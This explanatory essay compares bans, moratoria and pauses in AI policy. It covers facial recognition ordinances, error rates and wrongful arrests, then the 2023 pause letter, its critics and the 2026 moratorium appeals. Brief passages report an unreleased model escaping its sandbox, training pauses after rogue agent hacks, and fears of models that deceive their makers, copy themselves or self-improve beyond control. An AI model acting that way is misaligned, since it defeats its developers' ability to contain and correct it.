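# Bans and pauses in AI policy: facial recognition, emotion recognition, autonomous weapons and frontier training

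## What bans, moratoria and pauses are, and who asks for them

The bluntest way for governments to restrict artificial intelligence (AI) is to ban it. Yu and Wessler, in *More than a dozen wrongful arrests*, count more than 20 US cities and other jurisdictions that bar their police from using facial recognition, software that matches an image of a face against one or more stored records. The European Union has banned some uses of facial recognition and some uses of emotion recognition, which infers a person's feelings or intentions from face, voice or other bodily data. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on catastrophic risks, made a different demand widely known with *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter asking developers to stop training the most capable AI models, at least for a while.

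A ban is a prohibition with no planned end. A moratorium lasts until a set date or until stated conditions, called exit conditions, are met. A pause is a moratorium on developing or training AI systems, as opposed to using them. A use ban forbids using a technology for some purpose, or its use by some class of users, but leaves its development legal. Campaigners don't always use the terms this way. The Statement on Superintelligence, a 2025 appeal with more than 134,000 signatures, asks for a "prohibition" on developing AI that would far surpass human abilities. But it names two exit conditions, broad scientific consensus that the work will be safe and strong public support, so under these definitions it asks for a moratorium.

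Five questions are enough to describe any such measure: what it prohibits (use, sale or development), whom it binds, how long it lasts, what ends it, and what happens to violators. The Somerville City Council's *Banning the usage of facial technology surveillance in Somerville* (2019), an ordinance from a small city next to Boston, is a simple example. The council passed it unanimously on 27 June 2019, according to the state branch of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU of Massachusetts, 2019). The 2023 letter is a good contrast.

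| Question | Somerville ordinance | Pause letter |
|---|---|---|
| What does it prohibit? | Obtaining, keeping, accessing or using a face surveillance system, or information from one | Training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4 |
| Whom does it bind? | City departments and officials, and contractors or vendors acting for the city | All AI labs |
| How long does it last? | No end date | At least six months |
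| What ends it? | No exit condition; the council would have to repeal it | No firm condition, though labs and outside experts should use the time to write shared safety protocols |
| What happens to violators? | City bodies may not admit the evidence, the city must delete the data, victims can sue for at least $1,000, and employees risk suspension or dismissal | No penalty; if labs do not stop quickly, governments should impose a moratorium |

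A court can check compliance with Somerville's ordinance fairly easily, because the police department either has the software or doesn't. The letter is harder to apply. It uses GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, as its threshold but gives no measure of power, and a lab cannot be sure how powerful a model will be before training it. The contrast is partly because the letter is a request, and nobody expects a request to come with fines. The two also differ in reach. The letter was addressed to every lab in the world, while the ordinance binds only the city itself, so a shop in Somerville may still scan its customers' faces and the vendor may sell to the next town.

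Cities also differ. *San Francisco Bans Facial-Recognition Tools for Its Police and Other City Departments* (Mehrotra, 2019) reported that San Francisco was the first US city to adopt such a ban. The city is more lenient on the fifth question. A December 2019 amendment, *Acquisition, Retention, and Use of Surveillance Technology* (San Francisco Board of Supervisors, 2019), requires residents to give the city 30 days to correct a violation before they can sue.

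### How facial recognition works

*Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2019), a study by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes how facial recognition programs work. A detector finds the face in an image. A neural network, trained by the developer on photographs labelled by identity, converts the face into a list of numbers called a template. The program then compares two templates, computes a similarity score on a scale the vendor chooses, and reports a match if the score reaches a threshold.

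Verification compares one face with one record, as when a phone checks that its owner is holding it. Identification searches for one face among many records. British police, for instance, compare a suspect's image with more than 19 million custody photographs, according to Wilding and Boffey in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*. Live facial recognition applies identification to a camera feed. The software checks each passer-by against a watchlist and alerts an officer when the match score is high enough.

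Raising the match threshold reduces false positives, in which the system matches two strangers, but increases false negatives, in which it fails to match two photographs of the same person. Lowering it does the reverse. No setting removes both kinds of error, because some strangers look more alike than two photographs of one person taken years apart. Grother and colleagues explain that in police investigations the operator may set the threshold to zero, so that every search returns a fixed number of candidates, say 50, whether or not the right person is in the database. Any identification then depends on the officer who reviews the candidates.

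Wilding and Boffey found that UK police forces successfully lobbied to use a system with a known bias against women, young people and ethnic minorities, after complaining that a more accurate version gave them fewer potential suspects. The match threshold affects who is misidentified. Computer Weekly reported that when the UK's National Physical Laboratory tested a live system, false positives rose at the lower thresholds of 0.58 and 0.56 and began to affect Black people significantly more often than Asian or white people.

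### Unequal error rates

Early campaigns for city bans relied heavily on *Gender Shades*, a 2018 study by the computer scientists Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru. Campus Safety's *Boston City Departments Can No Longer Use Facial Recognition* (2020) gives the study's most widely repeated figure, an error rate of up to 35% for darker-skinned women. Supporters of Boston's ban cited such results, and one councillor spoke of "an obvious racial bias". But *Gender Shades* tested programs that classify a face as male or female, not whether a program can tell one person from another. Grother and colleagues complain that people widely cite such studies against facial recognition anyway, and they designed their own tests partly to fill the gap.

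In those tests, NIST ran 189 algorithms from 99 developers on 18.27 million images of 8.49 million people, taken from US mugshots, immigration applications, visa files and border crossings. False positive rates often differed between groups by a factor of 10 to more than 100. On the good-quality application photographs, the rates were highest for West African, East African and East Asian people and lowest for Eastern Europeans. On mugshots, they were highest for American Indians. Women had more false positives than men, and children and the elderly had more than the middle-aged. False negatives varied much less, usually by a factor below 3.

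This gap in false positives was common in 2019 but not inevitable. Some of the most accurate identification algorithms showed no detectable difference. Several algorithms from China had low false positive rates on East Asian faces, which suggests, but doesn't prove, that the choice of training photographs matters a good deal.

The industry replied that error rates can differ between groups by a large ratio and still be very low. The Security Industry Association's *What NIST Data Shows About Facial Recognition and Demographics* points out that only four of 116 algorithms tested on mugshots had a false match rate above 1% for any group. This is a fair point about verification, but it is less reassuring for searches. At a false match rate of 1% per comparison, a search through a million strangers produces about 10,000 false matches, so an operator has to set a far stricter threshold to get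 useful results.

The most accurate algorithms have since improved a lot. In NIST's July 2024 results, an algorithm from the Japanese company NEC missed 0.15% of the people it should have found while producing a false candidate in one search per thousand, according to ID Tech's *NIST's Latest FRTE Report Shows State of the Art* (2024). In August 2026 the French vendor Idemia reported first place in NIST's mugshot searches, including one of a gallery of 12 million identities, and over 40% fewer errors on visa photographs than its 2025 entry had made, according to ID Tech's *IDEMIA reports top placements in latest NIST face recognition tests* (2026).

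The algorithms police use can be much worse than the best on the market. Quinn reported that the National Physical Laboratory (2025) tested the algorithm behind the UK's national police database and found false positive rates of 0.04% for white people, 4.0% for Asian people and 5.5% for Black people. The gap was roughly a hundredfold, six years after NIST published its warning. The figures come from a lower setting of the system, according to a press report in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of AI failures. The Home Office responded that it had bought a new algorithm with no statistically significant bias.

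Better accuracy weakens only the argument that facial recognition should be banned because it makes mistakes. The Somerville ordinance opens with a different argument, that widespread face surveillance amounts to making everyone carry and display an identity card at all times, and a program that made no mistakes would make that problem worse.

### Wrongful arrests

By June 2026, 15 people in the United States were publicly known to have been wrongfully arrested after a false facial recognition match, according to the ACLU's *Florida Man Sues Police Over Wrongful Arrest* (2026). The earliest case listed is that of Nijeer Parks, arrested by New Jersey police in February 2019. Most of the 15 are Black. The ACLU campaigns against police use of the technology and represents some of the plaintiffs, but the cases have names, places and dates that anyone can check. The true number is probably higher,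 since police do not always disclose that they used the software. Nobody has a good figure for how many searches produced correct matches, so the list cannot be used to calculate an error rate.

Kimberlee Williams was arrested after a facial recognition match. Someone in Maryland had impersonated bank customers and withdrawn money from their accounts. A bank investigator sent a security image to an email list of police and private investigators, and someone on the list ran it through facial recognition and replied with Williams's name. Detectives compared the photographs and thought they looked alike. Williams, who lived in Oklahoma and had never been to Maryland, spent six months in jail.

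Yu and Wessler stress that the software is built to find lookalikes, so a false match is likely to convince a human too. In at least seven of the cases, police put the match into a photo lineup, where a witness picked out the innocent person who most resembled the culprit. Robert Dillon was arrested this way in Florida, although he lived more than 300 miles from the crime and licence plate readers had no record of his car nearby.

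Careless police work played a part in all this, which could be a reason for stricter police rules rather than a ban, and some places have chosen stricter rules. Detroit no longer lets officers request a warrant based only on a facial recognition lead and a photo lineup. ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) reported that in November 2026 a federal judge in Kentucky held that an uncorroborated AI match cannot justify an arrest, and refused to dismiss a suit against the detective involved. Supporters of bans can point to the complaint in that case, which alleges that the department already had a policy of treating matches only as leads and that the detective relied on a match anyway.

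### What frontier training is

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability yet reached, and a frontier training run is the computation that produces one. The first and largest stage is pretraining. The model predicts what comes next in an enormous quantity of text and other data, and the training program adjusts billions of internal numbers (the weights) to improve its predictions. Pretraining runs on thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months and uses most of the computing power in the whole process. In later stages, such as reinforcement learning, the developer rewards the model for completing tasks well. A company can stop one stage and continue another. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic follows OpenAI in pausing some AI training following rogue agent hacks* that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, temporarily halted some reinforcement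 learning in September 2026. Ortutay (2026) reported in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* that the company said in November it was delaying the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks.

People who want frontier training stopped think the danger begins before a model is sold. Developers cannot reliably predict what a larger model will be able to do or control how it will behave, and the 2023 letter warned of "loss of control of our civilization". If a system can deceive its makers, copy itself or break into computers, a rule about how customers may use it comes too late. The worry became more concrete in August 2026, when OpenAI paused frontier training efforts after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it (Heath, 2026, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*). A ban on particular uses would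 not have covered that model, because it had no users. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, shares much of the worry but rejects a full pause as "both infeasible and undesirable". He argues that authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first, that the benefits are great, and that safe development is possible.

### The two groups of advocates

AI ethics advocates put present harms first, such as discrimination, surveillance and the exploitation of workers. Many are civil liberties lawyers, digital rights campaigners or academics who audit systems already in use. They can usually name the people harmed, and they direct most of their demands at whoever deploys the technology, such as a police force, an employer or an army. The Association for Progressive Communications' *AI-accelerated warfare must stop* (2026), a joint statement against AI in military targeting, is typical.

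AI safety advocates worry most about catastrophic risks, especially the loss of human control over advanced AI. They include machine learning researchers, philosophers, nonprofit staff and some employees of the companies they worry about. Because the event they fear has not happened, their evidence comes mostly from tests, incidents and arguments about where the technology is heading. They argue that society cannot wait for a first case because the harm would be irreversible. They think the risk comes from building the systems, so they direct their demands at developers.

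Plenty of people fit both descriptions or neither, and the overlap grew in 2026. Fight for the Future, which published *Don't trust the AI bros. But take the danger of AI seriously* (2026), is a digital rights group that became known for its campaigns against AI surveillance and warfare. Its director, Evan Greer, distrusts the company heads who warn about AI but thinks people should believe their warnings. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) lists the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and the Congress of Christian Leaders alongside Pause AI, which calls for a pause on AI.

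By September, Volker Türk, the United Nations human rights chief, was asking for international red lines on AI (Stanciuc, *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI*, 2026). Days later, Amodei called on AI companies to coordinate a slowdown, and Elon Musk of xAI and Sam Altman of OpenAI publicly supported him (AFP, *UN Calls for 'Urgent Action' To Rein In AI*, 2026). That same month, human rights organisations also appealed for a moratorium on frontier AI (Business and Human Rights Centre, *60+ civil society organisations and experts call for a global moratorium*). Free-expression groups, including Nigeria's Media Rights Agenda, added their names in October (Media Rights Agenda, *MRA Joins IFEX Members, Experts in Call for Global Moratorium*, 2026).

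| Date | Who | Measure or appeal |
|---|---|---|
| April 2013 | Campaign to Stop Killer Robots | Begins its appeal for a treaty banning autonomous weapons |
| May 2019 | San Francisco | First US city to ban its departments from using facial recognition |
| June 2019 | Somerville City Council | Bans city use of face surveillance |
| June 2020 | IBM, Amazon, Microsoft | Stop or suspend sales of facial recognition to US police |
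| June 2020 | Boston | Bans city use of facial recognition |
| March 2023 | Future of Life Institute | Letter asking for a pause of at least six months |
| February 2025 | European Union | Bans on some emotion recognition and police use of live facial recognition take effect, with exceptions |
| Autumn 2025 | Statement on Superintelligence | Appeal for a moratorium on developing superintelligence |
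| March 2026 | *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* | Unions, faith groups and AI safety groups ask for human control of AI |
| June 2026 | Association for Progressive Communications | Publishes a joint appeal against AI-accelerated warfare |
| August 2026 | OpenAI | Pauses frontier training efforts |
| September 2026 | Anthropic | Temporarily halts some reinforcement learning |
| September 2026 | More than 60 civil society groups and experts | Appeal for a global moratorium on frontier AI |
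| November 2026 | Anthropic | Announces a delay of at least six weeks to its next pretraining run |

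## What the public letters say, and why each side objected to the other's

Most demands to limit frontier AI have come as open letters. A letter is good evidence of what its organisers want and the reasons they will give in public, but poor evidence of how many people agree, because nobody counts those who read it and declined, and nobody can tell from a signature which sentence persuaded the signer. PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development* reported that early signatures on the 2023 pause letter included fake ones for Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, and Xi Jinping. The organisers explained in the Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) that the text had leaked early and that people had added names maliciously. They also admitted that their genuine signatories did not all agree with them "a hundred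 percent".

### The pause letter and the reply to it

Staff at the Future of Life Institute wrote the letter after consulting computer scientists such as Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, who both signed. Musk, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and economist Daron Acemoglu also signed, and by 5 May 2023 the letter had 27,565 signatures. The signatories objected that labs were racing to build systems that nobody, including the builders, could understand, predict or reliably control. They wanted to reverse the burden of proof, so that developers would build a powerful system only once they had good grounds for thinking its effects would be positive and its risks manageable. The larger the potential effects, the stronger those grounds would have to be.

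Besides the pause, the signatories wanted dedicated AI regulators, tracking of large pools of computing power, watermarks on synthetic media, outside audits, legal liability for harm and public money for safety research. Work on existing models could continue, and they hoped it would make those models more accurate and easier to understand.

The letter begins with a sentence about the risks of AI with "human-competitive intelligence", and a footnote cites 12 works in support. The first is *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a 2021 paper on the harms of large language models, which generate text. Four of its authors, Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru (who also co-wrote *Gender Shades*), Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, published a reply on 31 March 2023. Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research* quotes them at length. They agreed with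 several of the letter's recommendations and had proposed some, such as watermarking, two years earlier, but they thought "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed them. In *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, published by DAIR, the research institute Gebru founded, they argue that harm comes from the people and corporations who deploy automated systems, so regulation should focus on transparency, accountability and exploitative labour practices.

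Max Tegmark, the institute's president, defended the citation in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, saying that citing someone means only that they endorse the sentence in question. That defense doesn't help much here, because "human-competitive intelligence" is one of the phrases the four authors rejected.

Their reply, and the criticism that other people added that week, contains at least five separate objections. They are not equally good.

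### Hype

The four authors accused the letter's signatories of worrying about imaginary "powerful digital minds". Bender agreed that the labs were in an out-of-control race but insisted nobody had built a digital mind or was building one, according to Popular Science's *There’s a glaring issue with the AI moratorium letter*. The authors also thought this kind of language is itself harmful because it leads people to believe a sentient being wrote the text on their screen.

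The Future of Life Institute's answer assumed that artificial general intelligence (AI that matches the best humans at almost any task) was possible and might come sooner than many expected. The institute accepted that this could be wrong, but thought the consequences if it was right were too large to ignore. It also gave examples that didn't depend on general intelligence. In 2022, for instance, researchers had shown that a model meant to design medicines could also design biochemical weapons.

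Events have gone against the critics on capability. AI systems now write software at a superhuman level and make breakthroughs in frontier mathematics, as OpenAI's Shantanu Jain wrote in a comment on *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement by employees of AI companies. The critics' complaint about "minds" has held up better, since a program can prove theorems without anyone knowing whether it has an inner life. But the case for a pause never depended on AI systems having minds, because a model that can break out of its containment is a problem for its developer whether or not it is conscious.

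Émile Torres, a philosopher and historian who studies existential risk, made a different accusation about hype, telling Popular Science that the people now panicking had themselves persuaded billionaires to fund general AI by promoting it as humanity's saviour. If that is true, it is embarrassing for some of the letter's supporters, but it would not make the technology any safer.

### Attention to present harms

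Sarah Myers West, managing director of a nonprofit that studies AI's social effects, objected that the letter's focus on hypothetical risks "distracts from the regulation and enforcement we need in the here and now", according to the AI Now Institute's *Elon Musk and several other technologists call for a pause*. Mitchell told Reuters that ignoring present harms was a privilege some people didn't have.

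Part of this is correct. The letter mentions propaganda and lost jobs, but not discrimination, police surveillance or the workers who clean up training data. Torres pointed to Kenyan contractors who had reviewed graphic content for ChatGPT at poverty-level wages. In a Q&A published the same day as the critics' reply, the Future of Life Institute listed discrimination, concentrated economic power and damage to workers among the harms that concerned it, and argued that people could work on both kinds of problem.

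The claim that the letter drew attention away from other work is harder to establish. The Conversation's *Let’s base AI debates on reality, not extreme fears about the future* gives the example of two Canadian letters, by artists and by civil liberties organisations, that received less attention than the pause letter. But nobody knows how much attention they would have received without the pause letter, and a letter signed by Musk was likely to get more coverage anyway.

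The institute claimed the opposite effect. It noted that in the same week the Center for AI and Digital Policy asked the US Federal Trade Commission to stop new GPT releases, and UNESCO used the letter to urge governments to move faster on its AI ethics principles. The institute had an interest in taking credit for this, and the centre's president had signed the letter. Still, the EU's bans on some emotion recognition and some police facial recognition took effect less than two years later, so the talk of catastrophe did not stop lawmakers from restricting present uses. The talk may have hurt AI ethics advocates in less visible ways, such as by reducing their funding or their meetings with officials.

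Shiri Dori-Hacohen, a computer scientist whose work the letter also cited, argued in her research that AI already in use could affect decisions about climate change and nuclear war. "AI does not need to reach human-level intelligence to exacerbate those risks," she told Reuters. If she is right, the pause had a serious gap even for people who care only about catastrophe, since it would have left every existing system running.

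### Longtermism

Longtermism is the view that shaping the distant future is among the most important moral tasks, largely because future people could vastly outnumber those alive now. Axbom (2023) quotes the *Stochastic Parrots* researchers, who were "not surprised" to see such a letter from a longtermist organisation. They associated the institute with a future of enhanced posthumans, space colonies and "trillions of digital people".

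A sponsor's philosophy can help explain what a letter leaves out. Someone who gives great weight to trillions of future people may be less concerned about a police department's software. But an objection to the organisers' motives can't settle whether frontier training is dangerous, and people don't need to be longtermists to worry about a catastrophe that would kill people alive today. Dan Hendrycks, director of the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, defended the letter on simpler grounds, telling Reuters that it is sensible to consider events that look unlikely but would be devastating.

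### Vague scope

Mitchell complained that it was unclear which systems would count as "more powerful than GPT-4". The Future of Life Institute more or less conceded this. It suggested that the amount of computation used in a training run was a good proxy for power, and that a pause could apply to runs above a set amount, called a compute threshold. The idea was workable, but it wasn't in the letter, and the institute didn't propose a number.

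The pause's six-month length was also a problem. The institute acknowledged that the safety work would "undoubtedly take longer", but in the same document it reassured readers that six months was too short for other countries to catch up. A pause long enough to finish the work would lose that advantage.

### Who benefits

Musk co-founded OpenAI, left on poor terms and then signed a letter calling for a pause that would have stopped OpenAI from training a successor to its best model. The Musk Foundation gave the institute about $4.2 million in 2021, more than any other listed donor, according to PC Gamer. In July 2023 Musk announced a rival AI company, xAI. Tegmark told Reuters that Musk had no part in drafting the letter and called the idea of a plot against a competitor "quite hilarious".

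In *The hypocritical call to pause giant AI*, Spinellis pointed out that a ceiling just above GPT-4 would let other companies, including some whose staff had signed the letter, improve their models until they reached it. This criticism holds whatever Musk intended, because any limit set at the current leader's level gives everyone behind it time to catch up. A supporter of the pause could accept that in order to stop the race at the frontier, but the letter didn't discuss it.

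*AI Harms Are Already Here*, from the research institute Data & Society, raised a related concern about who would write the rules. It backed the *Stochastic Parrots* statement and argued that the last thing anyone needed was more self-regulation by the industry. The pause letter called for outside experts and audits, but it also proposed that the labs help design the safety protocols.

In May 2023, more than 350 executives and researchers signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war (Goudarzi, 2023). The statement didn't ask anyone to stop doing anything. Its signers included Altman, Google DeepMind head Demis Hassabis and the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton.

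### Criticism in the other direction

AI safety advocates who wanted rules for general-purpose systems had no reason to oppose the use bans in the European Commission's first draft of the AI Act, because they were asking for additions to it. The draft, published in April 2021, classified AI by intended purpose, so it largely left out models without a fixed purpose. Use bans alone would have left companies free to develop ever more capable versions of these models. The Future of Life Institute listed the AI Act among the measures it had supported, along with arms control for autonomous weapons.

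AI safety advocates who opposed facial recognition bans are hard to find. Most of the criticism between the two groups came from AI ethics advocates, probably because a ban on police face searches did not harm safety advocates' interests, while many ethics advocates believed that the pause letter was using up scarce public attention.

### From a pause to red lines and superintelligence

By 2025 campaigners were raising both kinds of concern in the same documents. In September of that year the French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society, both nonprofits, launched the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, which urged governments to agree by the end of 2026 on what AI must never do and what people must never do with it. The organisers' examples include mass surveillance and autonomous weapons, as well as AI systems that copy or substantially improve themselves without human permission. They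 cite the EU's list of banned practices as a precedent, using existing bans on particular uses to argue that limits on frontier AI are possible.

The signatories come from both groups. PauseAI and the Center for AI Safety signed, and so did the director of Reporters Without Borders and Kate Crawford, a scholar who co-founded the AI Now Institute. The organisers say they don't endorse any particular red line and want scientists and diplomats to settle the definitions, so people could sign without agreeing on what the red lines should be.

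The Statement on Superintelligence followed on 22 October 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025). Soon afterwards, the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* reported more than 50,000 signatures, well under half of the later total. The signatories range from Steve Bannon, the right-wing broadcaster, to Mary Robinson, a former UN human rights chief. They want to stop AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks, so the ban would not cover current models. It would have no time limit and would last until there is scientific consensus on safety and strong public support.

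Signatories of the superintelligence statement disagree about what it proposes. In *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, Hardin (2026) quotes Russell describing it as "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", just a proposal to require adequate safety measures. Another signatory, writing in Asia Times, called it an "unequivocal call for a global ban". The text supports both readings because nobody knows whether its conditions are achievable. The statement is a demanding safety requirement if scientists can learn to control superintelligence, and a permanent ban if they can't.

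*The Pro-Human AI Declaration* of March 2026 drew endorsements from organisations that usually campaign on quite different issues. They include Public Citizen, a consumer group; the Center for Countering Digital Hate; Common Cause, which campaigns for accountable government; and the technology institute of the AFL-CIO, the largest US union federation. In 2023 Dori-Hacohen had cited Common Cause's work on misinformation on Twitter to argue that it was "pretty rich" for Musk to sign the pause letter. Common Cause and the institute that wrote that letter both put their names to the 2026 declaration.

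### The employees' statement

On 28 July 2026, employees of the AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*. It had more than 1,200 signatures at launch (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*) and later reached 1,386. The signatories include Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. They believe their companies may be close to automating AI research. This could lead to recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that makes their successors more capable, perhaps too quickly for anyone to understand or control the results.

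Their request is more modest. They want the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for slowing frontier AI, so that a slowdown is possible if it becomes necessary. They do not ask anyone to slow down yet, which is why Amodei could sign while rejecting a full pause. Some signatories want more. Leo Gao of OpenAI commented that surviving the race would require coordination to slow it down, and that no company or country was willing to stop alone.

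Four days earlier, Microsoft had organised a letter that took nearly the opposite position. *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* was signed by 235 companies, and later by OpenAI. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, read it as an attempt to dissuade the US government from restricting open-weight models, whose internal numbers anyone can download. A government that can slow frontier training might well want to restrict open-weight models too. OpenAI signed Microsoft's letter while its chief scientist signed the other one, so employees' signatures are a poor guide to what their employer will lobby for.

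### The rights groups' moratorium

The civil society call of 29 September 2026, which Media Rights Agenda published in full, asks for far more. It demands an immediate global moratorium on developing, financing and selling frontier models while governments negotiate a binding agreement. It also demands that companies stop deploying the models and that investors pause funding, disclose their exposure and press the companies they own to comply.

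The moratorium would last until five exit conditions are met:

- Independent assessors certify advanced models against international safety and human rights standards before release, and check that containment and shutdown work.
- Companies disclose what they spend on development and on safety, along with serious incidents and failed tests.
- Companies identify and prevent harm to people and the environment, with civil and criminal liability for executives.
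- Governments prohibit capabilities that nobody can reliably control, including recursive self-improvement that could outrun containment.
- Strict controls apply to AI in critical sectors such as health and finance.

The fourth condition is odd because the moratorium would end only after governments had banned part of what it suspended, whereas a moratorium normally ends by allowing the suspended activity again. A laboratory that met every other condition could resume training models but still could not build one that improves itself beyond anyone's control.

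Rights groups have also asked for more familiar moratoria. CADE, a civil society project on digital governance, describes one proposal to suspend the sale and use of AI that poses a high risk to human rights, such as remote biometric recognition. Unlike that proposal, the September call covers AI development. Development was the main thing that AI ethics advocates had disliked AI safety advocates for emphasising.

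It also deals with much of what the critics disliked in 2023. One sentence covers existential risk, and the next covers fraud, surveillance, weapons, misinformation, lost entry-level jobs and concentrated power. The signatories work on subjects such as labour rights, racial justice and civil liberties, so it would be hard to accuse them of caring only about the far future. The moratorium also extends to the deployment and sale of existing frontier models, which closes the gap that Dori-Hacohen found. It would stop all frontier developers at once, so those in second place would not gain time to catch up.

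It answers the other two objections less well. The signatories treat the companies' acceptance of a slowdown as a "significant admission" that capabilities are advancing faster than safeguards. Someone who suspects that companies exaggerate the power of their products could read the same remarks as advertising.

The newer proposal's scope is vaguer than that of the 2023 pause letter. The signatories define frontier AI as "advanced or autonomous" models that could cause severe or widespread harm, but they name no model and give no compute threshold. The pause letter was also hard to apply, but it used a known model, GPT-4, as its reference point. Under the newer definition, a regulator would have to judge a model's potential for harm before knowing whether the moratorium covered it, and a company with an older or smaller model would have many grounds to dispute that judgment.

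### How far the two groups have converged

The demands have moved closer together. In 2023 the *Stochastic Parrots* authors called talk of an AI apocalypse a dangerous distraction. On 30 September 2026 the Business and Human Rights Centre, a human rights organisation, published an opinion piece titled *A global moratorium is the only path to avoid AI apocalypse*.

There is less evidence that the critics have changed their minds. Crawford signed the red lines call. Laura Weidinger, a Google researcher, signed *Pacing the Frontier* and objected in her comment to a "mindless race" without assurances about governance, safety or the public interest. The pause letter had also cited her 2021 paper on the ethical and social risks of language models, but she did not help write the 2023 reply. Some critics still make the distraction argument. *How AI Companies Want to Be Governed* (Pielemeier, Kakkar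 and colleagues, 2026) surveyed the reaction to the companies' calls for regulation, and its example of pushback from advocates was a Wired story about a prominent critic who thinks the talk of doom is meant to distract people.

A missing signature doesn't prove disagreement either. In a Fast Company story about a later letter on accountability inside AI companies, Mitchell said she had stopped signing some letters she agreed with, out of what she supposed was "fatigue."

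Rights advocates also disagree among themselves. Three days after the moratorium call, another coalition published *Centering Human Rights in AI Governance*. Its members welcomed the warnings from AI companies and their employees, but wanted them to reinforce attention to AI's documented harms rather than displace it, according to the Association for Progressive Communications' *MAP-AI Open Letter*. Their main recommendations did not include a moratorium. They also preferred many overlapping initiatives to a comprehensive treaty with a single global regulator, and warned against cutting the public out of lawmaking because of urgency. An immediate worldwide halt would be hard to reconcile with that warning.

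*Converging Concerns, Diverging Approaches* (Pielemeier, 2026) compares this letter with three others from 2026: *Pacing the Frontier* and two on the independent evaluation of AI systems. Pielemeier directs the Global Network Initiative, which helped organise the human rights letter. All four letters respond to the pace of AI development and call for independent oversight. Yet they share relatively few signatories, which Pielemeier took as a sign of poor coordination across the field.

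Some of that separation was inevitable, because only employees of frontier companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, while the human rights letter came mainly from academics, civil society groups and technical experts outside the richest countries. The comparison also leaves out the September moratorium call, where shared signatories would be more informative. The call describes its authors' fields of work in some detail, and AI safety is not among them. They adopted a demand that AI safety advocates had made first, but wrote their own letter.

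## Abolition or reform: disagreements within each side

AI ethics advocates and AI safety advocates are also each divided between abolitionists, who want a technology stopped altogether, and reformists, who want it to continue under rules or audits, or at a slower pace.

### Abolishing facial recognition

The law professor Woodrow Hartzog and the philosopher Evan Selinger made the best-known abolitionist argument in *Facial Recognition Is the Perfect Tool for Oppression* (2018). People can't easily hide or change their faces, governments hold named photographs of most adults, and the cameras are already in the street, so an agency that wants to track everyone needs little more than software. Hartzog and Selinger expect any permitted use to expand because each extension is so easy, and they want a ban before institutions come to depend on the technology.

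Like the Somerville council's objection, this one applies even to software that makes no mistakes. In *Against Black Inclusion in Facial Recognition* (2017), the programmer and activist Nabil Hassein similarly saw no reason to help the software recognise Black faces better when the police would use it against Black people. In January 2019 more than 85 racial justice, faith and civil rights groups asked Amazon, Google and Microsoft not to sell the technology to governments at all.

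In *Facial Recognition Is the Plutonium of AI* (2019), Luke Stark, who studies the social effects of computing, compares facial recognition to plutonium, which has a few specialised uses but is too toxic for consumer goods. He thinks facial recognition is dangerous because turning faces into numbers gives institutions an apparently scientific way to sort people by race and gender. The comparison works better for police databases than for a phone that checks its owner's face, where it's hard to say who is harmed. An abolitionist could reply that harmless uses get people accustomed to the harmful ones.

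Abolitionists also distrust audits. *Actionable Auditing* (2019), by Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Joy Buolamwini, found that the three companies tested in *Gender Shades* had since released new versions of their software, with error rates for darker-skinned women 18 to 30 percentage points lower. Reformists see this as evidence that the audit worked, while abolitionists object that it gave the companies a better product to sell. Vendors do advertise their rankings in NIST's tests. Hartzog told a US Senate subcommittee in 2023 that transparency and bias reduction were "half measures" if lawmakers stopped there.

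### Reforming facial recognition

Reformists think the police have legitimate uses for facial recognition, such as identifying a murder suspect from a security camera, and that the law can separate these from mass surveillance. Clare Garvie, Alvaro Bedoya and Jonathan Frankle proposed detailed rules in *The Perpetual Line-Up* (2016). Police would need reasonable suspicion before running a search. They could search driving licence photographs only with a court order and for serious offences, and use live facial recognition only in emergencies. The rules would also require regular tests of the software's accuracy.

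Many reformists add that prosecutors should tell defendants about a facial recognition search. A defendant who knows that software produced the match can ask how good the photograph was and who else appeared among the candidates. In 2023 a New Jersey appeals court ordered prosecutors to give this kind of information to a defendant named Francisco Arteaga.

Massachusetts chose regulation over a ban. In December 2020 its legislature passed a police reform bill that would have barred almost all public agencies from using facial recognition. Governor Charlie Baker refused to sign it with the ban, and legislators accepted a compromise that still let police request searches. Outside emergencies, police needed a court order, which required less evidence than a warrant. The law also set up a commission, which in 2022 recommended requiring warrants, limiting searches to serious crimes and notifying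 defendants.

Some reformists have changed their minds. In *America Under Watch* (2019), Garvie and Laura Moy called for a moratorium on police use of facial recognition. Garvie had found a practice that an accuracy audit of the software would not have prevented. New York detectives who had a poor image of a beer thief ran a photograph of Woody Harrelson through the software instead, because they thought the thief looked like the actor.

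### Halting frontier AI, or promising to halt later

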